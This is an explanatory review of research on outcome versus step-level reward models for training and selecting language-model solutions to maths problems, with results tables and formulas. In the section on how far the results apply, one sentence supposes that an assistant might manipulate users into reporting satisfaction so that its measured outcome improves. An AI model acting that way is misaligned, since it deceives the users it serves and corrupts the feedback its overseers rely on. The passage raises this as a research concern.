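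Most of this advantage comes from the human-written solutions. The cleanest test of step judgements compares the ORM and the PRM when both choose among solutions from the imitation-trained model. Final-answer error was 14.8 per cent with the ORM and 14.1 per cent with the PRM, a difference of about nine problems. Trace error was 4.4 per cent with the ORM and 3.5 per cent with the PRM, a difference of about two solutions in 200. Both differences favour step judgements but are too small to show a reliable benefit.

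ORM-RL and PRM-RL also performed equally well when a reward model chose among 96 solutions. When the model wrote only one solution, using the most likely next word each time, ORM-RL did somewhat better, with a final-answer error of 31.2 per cent against 34.4 per cent for PRM-RL. The error was 35.0 per cent for final-answer RL and 41.1 per cent for imitation alone.

When training started from the five examples, trace error was 12.4 per cent with final-answer RL and 5.5 per cent with ORM-RL. Both methods rely on the same human labels, so the improvement must come from how they use them. Final-answer RL can keep the face-mask solution, because 12 is the right answer, and then trains the model to write more solutions like it. ORM-RL keeps only the solution with the highest score, which is less likely to contain nonsense if the ORM has learned to recognise good steps.

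Sound steps also made it easier to tell when a model was likely to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues let models decline to answer the 30 per cent of problems with the lowest reward-model scores. For the imitation-trained model with a PRM, final-answer error on the remaining problems fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only threefold for the model trained with final-answer RL.

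However, step supervision did not help with unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder collection, the models got between 60 and 70 per cent of final answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of training.

### What the labels cost

Outcome labels required much less human writing when the goal was a correct final answer. A final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while a human-written solution takes hundreds. If the average solution had 200 tokens, the 7,118 training problems would need about 1.4 million tokens of human writing, compared with at most about 28,000 for the answers alone.

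Uesato and colleagues compared the methods by tokens of supervision, not human time. The difference in human time is probably smaller, because someone who writes an answer key still has to solve each problem. Writing out the steps takes longer than writing a number, but not hundreds of times longer.

The PRM did not reduce the number of labels needed either, because it required the annotators' marks as well as the final answers used to train the ORM it started from. In these experiments, more human feedback on the steps led to sounder reasoning, but little or no improvement in final answers.

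Imitation saved practice because the model learned by copying human solutions and did not have to write any of its own during that training. Final-answer RL reached a similar final-answer error only after the model had practised on the training problems, with up to five rounds of 96 solutions per problem, which could total more than three million solutions. The human-written steps replaced much of this trial and error, but they were demonstrations, so the saving is only weak evidence of how much practice judgements of steps would save.

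We cannot answer that question from the results of the three kinds of expert iteration. Each ran for five rounds, and the researchers reported the best of the five resulting models, not how quickly each method improved, so we cannot tell whether PRM-RL reached a given error rate sooner than ORM-RL.

### Why a model trained on answers checks steps

The ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed more often with the step labels. On 162 annotated solutions with 913 steps, it agreed with the step labels 85 per cent of the time and with the final-answer labels 77 per cent of the time.

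Part of the difference may arise because the ORM scores each step without access to the later ones. Suppose a solution has five correct lines, then a mistake and a wrong answer. Every line gets the final-answer label "incorrect", but the first line contains no sign of the later mistake. If the ORM predicts "correct" there, it agrees with the step label and disagrees with the final-answer label it was trained on. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at the last step, where no later steps remain. There, the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

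Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to check the final answer. It does not see the answer key, so to check the answer directly it would have to solve the problem internally. Spotting an error in a line, such as a claim that there are two days in a day, is easier. The results on trace error, which covers only solutions with right answers, support this explanation. Using the ORM to choose among the imitation-trained model's solutions reduced trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. An ORM that looked only at the answers would not have favoured the sound solutions among those with right answers.

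Cobbe and colleagues, who developed the ORM approach, had offered a related explanation. Their reward model worked better when it predicted after every token than when it predicted only once, at the end. They suggested that the extra predictions made the model more likely to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer. But they also found that a small reward model could effectively judge solutions from a much larger model, and suspected that the small model often relied on rough clues instead of checking thoroughly.

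A more recent experiment shows when training on outcomes can produce a good step checker. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to examine a solution in writing, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only this prediction. With about 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, where the score combines accuracy at finding the first mistake with accuracy at recognising fully correct solutions.

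Fan and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much the checker's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y. R is what the model has taken in before it starts to reason, and D is whether the final answer is right. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning. The second allows for the checker's errors, which occur with probability P_e. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

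Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the checker is wrong 5 per cent of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. In mathematics, knowing the steps nearly settles the answer, leaving perhaps 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If the steps are less informative about success and leave 0.6 bits, that minimum falls to 0.11 bits.

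For language models that carry out tasks with tools, outcome training improved accuracy at finding the first wrong action by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Such a task can fail without any wrong action if the model leaves out a necessary one. In mathematics, one model kept getting better at predicting whether answers were right while getting worse at finding mistakes. Two older methods that learned from outcomes scored only 41.5 and 45.3 on ProcessBench, even with 197,000 solutions. Training on answers therefore does not always produce the step-checking that Uesato and colleagues observed.

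### How far the results apply

Uesato and colleagues expected the ORM to approximate step feedback less well outside mathematics. In a word problem, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward good steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into reporting that they are satisfied.

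Even within mathematics, a right final answer becomes a poorer guide to whether the reasoning is sound as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions that reached the right answer, taken from open language models available in 2024. The share with a wrong step was 3.5 per cent on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

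The near-tie between ORMs and PRMs has nevertheless appeared in other subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared them on questions from 14 fields. Among reward models that give a score directly, PRMs did better in mathematics, but the two kinds were about level across the wider range of subjects. Among reward models that write a critique first, ORMs did better. A language model supplied the step labels for these subjects, and its mistakes probably held the PRMs back, so accurate labels from experts might have given a different result.

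One weakness of the 2022 study is its measure of trace error. The ranges in the table are wide and overlap because annotators often disagreed about solutions with correct final answers. They gave the same verdict on 87 per cent of these solutions, but chance alone would produce about 80 per cent agreement, since most of the solutions were sound. One annotator marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct. The large gap between final-answer RL and imitation is more believable than any of the differences of a point or less.

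Because the PRM started from the ORM, the study also cannot show how well a PRM would perform without outcome training, or how much it would improve with more annotations. The researchers used test problems to choose the best of the five rounds of expert iteration, which makes expert iteration look slightly better than it should compared with imitation alone.

All the experiments used one base model and one set of problems, partly because it is expensive to recruit people who can check mathematical reasoning. The best final-answer error rate was 12.7 per cent, compared with the previous record of 16.8 per cent. Fan and colleagues have since reported 6.2 per cent on GSM8K for a model a tenth of the size, using a majority vote over eight solutions.

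## How many human labels does a step checker need?

Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on fewer than 10,000 step labels, and it chose correct answers about as well as an ORM. In 2023, a team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels and found that the PRM was clearly better. Few groups can afford labelling on that scale, so researchers looked for ways to produce the labels automatically. By 2025, models trained on the best automatic labels found errors better than models trained on OpenAI's human labels, but smaller numbers of human labels still helped.

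### PRM800K

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, the harder collection. Raters marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They could see the right final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them towards one method.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The raters produced nearly 1.09 million labels in all, but the researchers left out quality checks and labels from tasks a rater could not complete. To qualify for the main phase, raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions.

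The team trained a PRM on these labels and an ORM on the final answers of about ten times as many solutions. For each of 500 test problems, each model then chose one of up to 1,860 solutions. The PRM's choice had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, while the ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's advantage over the ORM at about 8 per cent. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, the PRM chose the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, the ORM 63.8 per cent and a majority vote 61.3 per cent.

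Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also ran a controlled test with smaller models. The large PRM replaced the human raters and labelled the same solutions in two ways. One set of labels marked the steps up to the first mistake, and another gave each solution a single verdict, which was "correct" only if every step passed. A third set came from checking the final answers. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and single verdicts worked noticeably better than final-answer checks.

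Single verdicts have an advantage over answer checks because they reject solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels also give the location of the mistake, which improved the reward model further. Marking the location takes a human rater little extra work because, without an answer key, the rater already has to look for the first mistake to tell whether the solution is sound.

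### Why the 2022 and 2023 results differ

The OpenAI team attributed the difference mainly to its larger number of labels, about eighty times as many as in the 2022 study. In the controlled test, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. With more step labels, the step-labeled approach did better.

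The problems were also harder. When most attempts contain a mistake, an ORM learns little from one more failed attempt, as in the ten-step example above. Even so, the PRM beat the ORM at every difficulty level within MATH.

The two studies also measured success differently. Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so a single overrated solution rarely decided the result. The OpenAI team took the highest-scoring solution from a much larger pool. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates. On the easiest problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not. The 2023 study counted only final answers and did not measure trace error, so it is evidence that step labels help to find right answers. The direct evidence on sound reasoning still comes from the 2022 study.

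### Choosing which solutions to label

A PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake, because it can usually detect the mistake already. So the OpenAI team gave raters mostly "convincing" wrong solutions, ones that the current PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 13 per cent of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer, though 74 per cent of the labelled steps were correct.

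*Let's Verify Step by Step* again used the large PRM in place of human raters to measure the benefit of selecting which solutions to label. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected, 80 per cent were the most convincing wrong ones, and the rest were the most convincing of the remainder. The paper estimates that this made the data 2.6 times as efficient as random selection, so 100,000 labels on selected solutions would be about as useful as 260,000 on random ones. The estimate comes from the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest selected dataset did slightly worse than its line predicted.

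The saving in human time is probably less than 2.6-fold, because convincing mistakes take longer to find than obvious ones. The test could not measure this because no person did the labelling.

A later method selects solutions the checker is unsure about. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, gave one PRM several output layers that each score every step. A solution was labelled only if the scores disagreed, or were near the middle of the range, at some step up to the first suspected mistake. With a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method needed half the labels to match the results of labelling everything. A reasoning model wrote the labels, so the method saved computation rather than human time.

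### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the raters altogether. They took a solution up to a given step and had a language model, the "completer", finish it several times. A program then checked each final answer against the answer key. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

$$y_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[a_j=a^{*}]$$

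Here N is the number of continuations, a_j is the answer that continuation j reaches, and a* is the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75. The researchers mostly used hard labels, which count a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

Math-Shepherd labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using eight continuations per step. If the average solution had six steps, that would take about 21 million continuations. This computation replaced human step labels, leaving the answer key as the only human input.

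The method's weakness is that the completer can often reach the right answer from a wrong step. In the face-mask problem described earlier, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Suppose the completer continues from that line eight times and reaches 12 six times. The line scores 0.75 and gets the hard label "correct", although any rater would reject it.

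Correct steps can also get wrong labels. On a hard problem, the completer might succeed only once in twenty attempts, even after a correct step. There is then about a two-thirds chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the label "incorrect". The score is also imprecise, since a step with a true success rate of 0.75 would score 0.5 or less about one time in nine.

More continuations make the soft score more precise, but they can make hard labels worse. If a wrong step still leads to the right answer 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 59 per cent with four continuations and 83 per cent with eight. Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. Hard labels were 86 per cent accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. Those steps came from GSM8K, where a wrong step usually leads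 to a wrong answer, so accuracy may be lower on harder problems.

Newer reasoning models add to the problem because a completer that checks earlier steps may correct a mistake and still reach the right answer. The wrong step then gets too high a score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this reflection-induced overestimation and tries to correct for it.

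Despite these errors, a PRM trained on the labels was useful. When it chose among 256 solutions from each of three models, it beat an ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. The larger gap on MATH supports the idea that step labels matter more on harder problems. On MATH, the PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they had four times as much data and their labels covered solutions like the ones they were testing, while PRM800K covers solutions written by GPT-4.

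### Human, sampled and model-written labels

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge each step directly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) compared all three sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They tested how well the resulting PRMs found mistakes on ProcessBench, and had each PRM choose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven collections.

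| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, average | ProcessBench, GSM8K part | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
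| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The best error-finder was trained on human labels, and it used the fewest examples. Its advantage was largest on olympiad-level problems such as those in Omni-MATH, even though the raters had seen only MATH problems. On the easy GSM8K problems, an error-finder trained on the new continuation labels did better.

The ranking of the last three rows reverses when the PRMs choose among solutions. The differences are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all four PRMs, with 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test's scoring. A solution counts as a success if its final answer is right, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a right answer with bad reasoning, and may lose points. Among 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but bad reasoning, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found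 the mistake in 1.2 per cent, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 28.2 per cent. The scoring also helps reconcile the study with the earlier claim that continuation labels beat PRM800K, since that claim rested on choosing right answers.

Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so they give the fairest comparison of label sources. The lead of human labels could come partly from the solutions in PRM800K, which OpenAI selected because they were hard to judge. The lead also depends on which model is the judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge here, itself scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, so labels from a stronger judge might have closed the gap.

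The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the model judge placed the first mistake at the same step. This left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 examples, and a PRM trained on them found mistakes about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels. After filtering a larger dataset in the same way, the team found that hard labels worked much better than soft ones. A score of 0.75 on a correct step mostly reflects how difficult the rest of the problem is, and training on such scores makes the PRM less able to tell right steps from wrong ones.

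The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on filtered labels, with no steps labelled by humans. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the one trained on PRM800K, and found 56 per cent of the mistakes in the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. Duan and colleagues later reached 75.0 by labelling only the uncertain solutions from a pool of more than a million. Their labelling required an estimated 6 per cent as much generated text as the Qwen team's.

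### A few step labels and many outcomes

Outcome labels are cheap, so another approach is to use them to get more from a small number of human step labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat a solution as being in one of two states after each step: valid, or containing a mistake that is still unresolved. For step t, their PRM estimates a break probability α, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it puts an earlier mistake right. The probability p that the solution is valid then changes as follows:

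$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

In one example, a model has to rewrite 7/√75 without a square root in the denominator. After three good steps, p is 0.987. In the fourth step, the model writes that it is cancelling a common factor of 7, but there is no such factor. The PRM's break probability is 0.600 and its repair probability is 0.358, so p falls to 0.40. In the fifth step, the model does not use the false claim and correctly simplifies √75 to 5√3. The break probability is 0.018 and the repair probability is 0.682, so p rises to 0.80.

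The formula lets the PRM learn from step labels, which correct p at a given step, and from outcome labels, which correct p at the end. Since the final p depends on every earlier break and repair, an outcome label also adjusts the PRM's estimates of those. Outcome labels also add information about repairs, which PRM800K mostly lacks because OpenAI's raters usually stopped at the first mistake.

Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mix of step and outcome labels, with three outcome-labeled solutions for every step-labeled one. The step labels came from a random fifth of PRM800K, at most about 160,000 labels. They also trained the same model on each kind of label alone. The table shows the share of correct answers when the PRM chose among finished solutions or guided a line-by-line search, and the average score on ProcessBench.

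| Training labels | Choosing finished solutions | Line-by-line search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Adding the human labels to the outcome labels improved selection of finished solutions by 0.2 points, search by 2.7 points and error-finding by 9.6 points. Raising the ratio from one to nine outcome-labelled solutions per step-labelled solution hardly changed the ProcessBench score, so more outcome labels could not replace the human labels for error-finding. The outcome labels were better than plain answer checks because their original creators had used another reward model to keep only high-confidence examples, which removes some solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

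The Qwen team's PRM still scored higher on ProcessBench, at 70.5 in the same tests. It is a larger model trained on far more step labels, all generated automatically, so the result does not show which method uses each label better.

A checker that reasons in writing before it judges can work with even fewer human labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step, and trained their checker to write similar ones. These checks involved about 8,000 human labels. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version scored up to 8 points higher than an ordinary PRM built from the same model and trained on 712,000 labels.

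This method uses the human labels as a filter. The model could already reason about mathematics, but without the extra training it often got stuck in loops, solved the problem again instead of checking the solution, or failed to give a usable verdict. If a rater needs two minutes per solution (an invented figure), labelling 1,000 solutions takes about 33 hours, and labelling the 75,000 in PRM800K takes 2,500 hours. The method saves labelling time but needs more computation when the checker is used, because the checker writes a long analysis of every solution.

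### Where human step labels still help

For mathematics with an answer key, a team can now train a good step checker without human step labels. The Qwen team's PRM is one example, and *FreePRM* (2025) reports 53.0 on ProcessBench without step labels of any kind, close to the 56.5 of the model trained on PRM800K. Human labels are most useful for recognising bad reasoning behind a right answer, where labels from continuations fail most often. The 9.6-point gain on ProcessBench from a fifth of PRM800K is the clearest recent measure of the value of human labels.

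Continuations also require an answer that a program can check. A legal argument or a research plan has no answer key, so step labels must come from human raters or a model judge. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes training the checker on a model judge's probabilities, without step labels or correct answers. The checker may then learn the judge's mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same judge would not reveal them. Testing therefore still requires human labels. Experts labelled the solutions in ProcessBench. In PRMBench, another test set, a language model inserted the errors and people verified them, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

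## Do step rewards shorten the reinforcement learning itself?

A step checker that chooses well among finished solutions may still not help a model trained on its scores reach the same performance in fewer attempts. In several experiments since 2024, step rewards reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of about two to six, but researchers computed those rewards from final outcomes, not from human judgments of the steps. One small model ended up performing worse when trained only on a reward model's step scores than when trained only on the answer check.

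### Learning from a check of the final answer

Many current reasoning models learn from a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A popular algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average:

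$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma(r)}$$

Here A_i is the advantage of solution i, r_i is its reward, and r̄ and σ(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token in the solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the boat problem, where the right answer is 16 litres.

| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
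|---|---|---|---|
| A: every line is sound | 16 | 1 | +1 |
| B: contains the two mistakes shown earlier | 16 | 1 | +1 |
| C: sound until a slip in the last multiplication | 1.6 | 0 | −1 |
| D: misreads the problem in the first line | 40 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Training encourages the mistakes in B as much as the sound lines in A, and discourages the correct distance calculation in C as much as the misreading in D. If only A had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, because a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer.

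If all four solutions had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the answer check. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all four attempts 66 per cent of the time, and all eight 43 per cent of the time. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model got no reward on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9 per cent after one pass through the training problems. On a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9 to 78.2 per cent.

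Step rewards could therefore reduce the practice a model needs by separating the good lines of a solution from the bad ones, and by giving the model something to learn from when every answer is wrong.

### Rewarding progress

Early work on finer feedback for language models relied on people. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) pointed out that one judgement of a long text gives a model little to learn from. People also find it hard to compare two long answers with different mixes of faults. The paper proposed asking people instead which part of an answer has which kind of problem.

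People would find it hard to give such feedback throughout a modern training run. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had their model write 1,024 new solutions before every update. Uesato and colleagues' annotators labelled 1,560 solutions in their whole project, enough for about one and a half updates.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, replaced the human judge with an estimate of how much each step helps. As in Math-Shepherd, the estimate comes from continuations. The reward for a step is the change in their success rate. If the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.4 before a step and 0.7 after it, the reward is 0.3. If the next step lowers the chance to 0.2, its reward is −0.5. The method adds a weighted version of this reward to the usual reward for the final answer.

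This reward can encourage a good step in a failed solution, whereas an answer check discourages every step in it. Math-Shepherd instead uses the success rate itself as the reward. For example, if a solution starts well and the next line only repeats the question, the success rate might stay at 0.7. That line would earn 0.7 under Math-Shepherd's rule and nothing under the progress rule.

The choice of prover, Setlur and colleagues' term for the model that finishes the solutions, matters a great deal. Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing on average. A policy-gradient algorithm already makes a step more likely according to how often solutions containing it succeed, so the progress reward would only repeat that information. Extra continuations might still make the estimate less noisy, but generating them takes more computation. A prover that is too strong does not help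 either, because it can recover from almost any step, so its success rate hardly changes from one step to the next.

If a prover makes K independent attempts, each with probability p of being right, then at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A step might, for example, raise p from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Attempts by the prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Reward for progress |
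|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover with four attempts shows the value of the step most clearly. When the researchers used progress to guide a search for solutions, a prover with four attempts also worked better than one with two or 32.

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task, where errors in a reward model could not affect the result. A small network had to produce a string of ten symbols that contained a hidden sequence of five, and it got the ordinary reward only if the whole sequence appeared. With nearly exact progress rewards added, it learned the task perfectly in 350 rounds of training, and the paper reports a tenfold gain in sample efficiency. The progress rewards helped only when they came from provers of middling strength.

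They then trained language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. To avoid running continuations at every step of training, they first trained a checker to predict progress and kept it fixed. The models matched the accuracy of ordinary outcome training in about a sixth as many iterations, and their final accuracy was more than 7 per cent higher. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though each soon surpassed it at mathematics.

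The models trained with progress rewards also produced more varied solutions. The researchers counted how many problems each model could solve given up to 128 attempts at each problem. With 64 or more attempts, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The one trained with progress rewards solved more than the outcome-trained model at every number of attempts. This supports the explanation that progress rewards preserve useful steps from failed solutions.

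### Rewards computed from past outcomes

Cui and colleagues found a way to produce rewards for every token without any continuations. Their method, PRIME, starts with two copies of the language model. One copy stays fixed as a reference, and the other becomes the reward model. The reward for a token depends on how much more or less likely the reward model considers it than the reference does:

$$r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

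Here y_t is the token, y_{<t} is the text before it, π_φ is the reward model, π_ref is the reference, and β is a scaling factor, which Cui and colleagues set to 0.05. A token with a probability of 0.6 in the reward model and 0.3 in the reference gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −0.035.

The reward model gives each token in a solution a reward. A sigmoid turns the sum of these rewards into a predicted chance that the final answer is right, and the model is trained to make this prediction accurate. If a kind of mistake keeps appearing in wrong solutions, its tokens get negative rewards, much as a stumble does when clips that contain it keep losing comparisons. The labels come only from the answer key, so the reward model can keep learning from each new batch of solutions as the policy changes.

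Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter model, using competition mathematics and programming problems. They reported a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency over the same type of training on final outcomes alone. That figure comes from rewards on the training problems, and the saving is less clear on separate test problems.

| Training | Training steps | AMC (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
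|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 240 | 47.0% | 73.2% | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 80 | 41.0% | 68.2% | 36.8% |
| PRIME | 160 | 42.2% | 72.0% | 36.5% |
| PRIME | 240 | 50.6% | 78.2% | 41.0% |

After 80 steps, PRIME's average score matched what outcome training reached in 240. The average then dipped slightly before rising again, so the early match may be partly luck. On AMC and MATH-500, PRIME was still below outcome training's 240-step scores after 160 steps, so it saved less than a third of the steps on those two tests. After 240 steps it was ahead on both.

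PRIME derives its token rewards from the same outcomes that the ordinary method uses, so its advantage cannot come from additional feedback. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that outcomes can contain most of the necessary information, which the algorithm has to extract. An earlier study of the same type of reward model, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), found that adding step labels did not improve results further when the model chose among finished solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards from this type of model may rely on superficial features of individual tokens and generalise worse to new kinds of text than the scores of an ordinary reward model.

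A related idea works for robots. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward a robot for doing what it did in earlier successful episodes and penalise it for doing what it did in failed ones:

$$r(s,a)=r^{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\;\text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{w^{+}(s,a)}{w^{-}(s,a)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for completing the task. In the second, w⁺ and w⁻ are how often the robot was in state s and took action a in successful and failed episodes, λ is a weight, and "clip" limits extreme values. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate. If it reaches for the bowl at a certain moment in 60 per cent of successful episodes and 15 per cent of failed ones, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. If it reaches for a drawer in 5 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, the logarithm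 is −1.39. Real robots almost never repeat a state exactly, so a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell successful episodes from failed ones.

The researchers proved that, if actions have predictable results, the best policy under this reward is also the best at completing the task. They tested the method only on robot manipulation and measured practice directly in environment steps. With the method, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model needed about half as many steps to succeed 90 per cent of the time on four simulated tasks. With another training algorithm, on 16 kitchen tasks, the method either halved the practice needed or led to a much higher success rate.

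It also learned faster than several other step rewards. One of these came from a large vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which estimated task progress from video frames. On a real robot arm, success rates rose above 80 per cent on three tasks, and on two of them training on outcomes alone did not improve performance. These results are good evidence that step rewards can reduce the practice needed, although language models might not benefit in the same way.

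### When every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses step rewards only where GRPO learns nothing. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. If some are right and some are wrong, training proceeds as usual. If all eight are wrong, a PRM scores their steps. The main experiments used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which was trained on automatic labels.

For each step, Agrawal and colleagues add its score to the scores of all later steps in the solution. They then compare these sums across the group, as GRPO does with rewards. The table shows the calculation for two wrong solutions, using invented scores.

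| Solution | Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.77 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.38 |
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.54 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.00 |

The first steps have the same score, but A's first step gets more credit because a good second step followed it. Summing also tends to give early steps more credit because more steps come after them.

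The paper reports that VeriGate improved accuracy by about 20 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of the relative gains on six tests, so tests with low scores count heavily. On one competition test, the larger model improved from 6.67 to 10 per cent by solving one more problem out of 30, which counts as a 50 per cent gain. In percentage points, the average improvement was about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

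The results for the smaller model show where the improvement came from.

| Source of the reward | When the PRM gives rewards | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check (GRPO) | never | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Answer check (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | never | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| PRM, one score per solution | always | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| PRM, scores for steps | always | 34.0% | 21.7% |
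| Answer check and PRM, one score per solution | when all answers are wrong | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Answer check and PRM, scores for steps (VeriGate) | when all answers are wrong | 41.6% | 27.8% |

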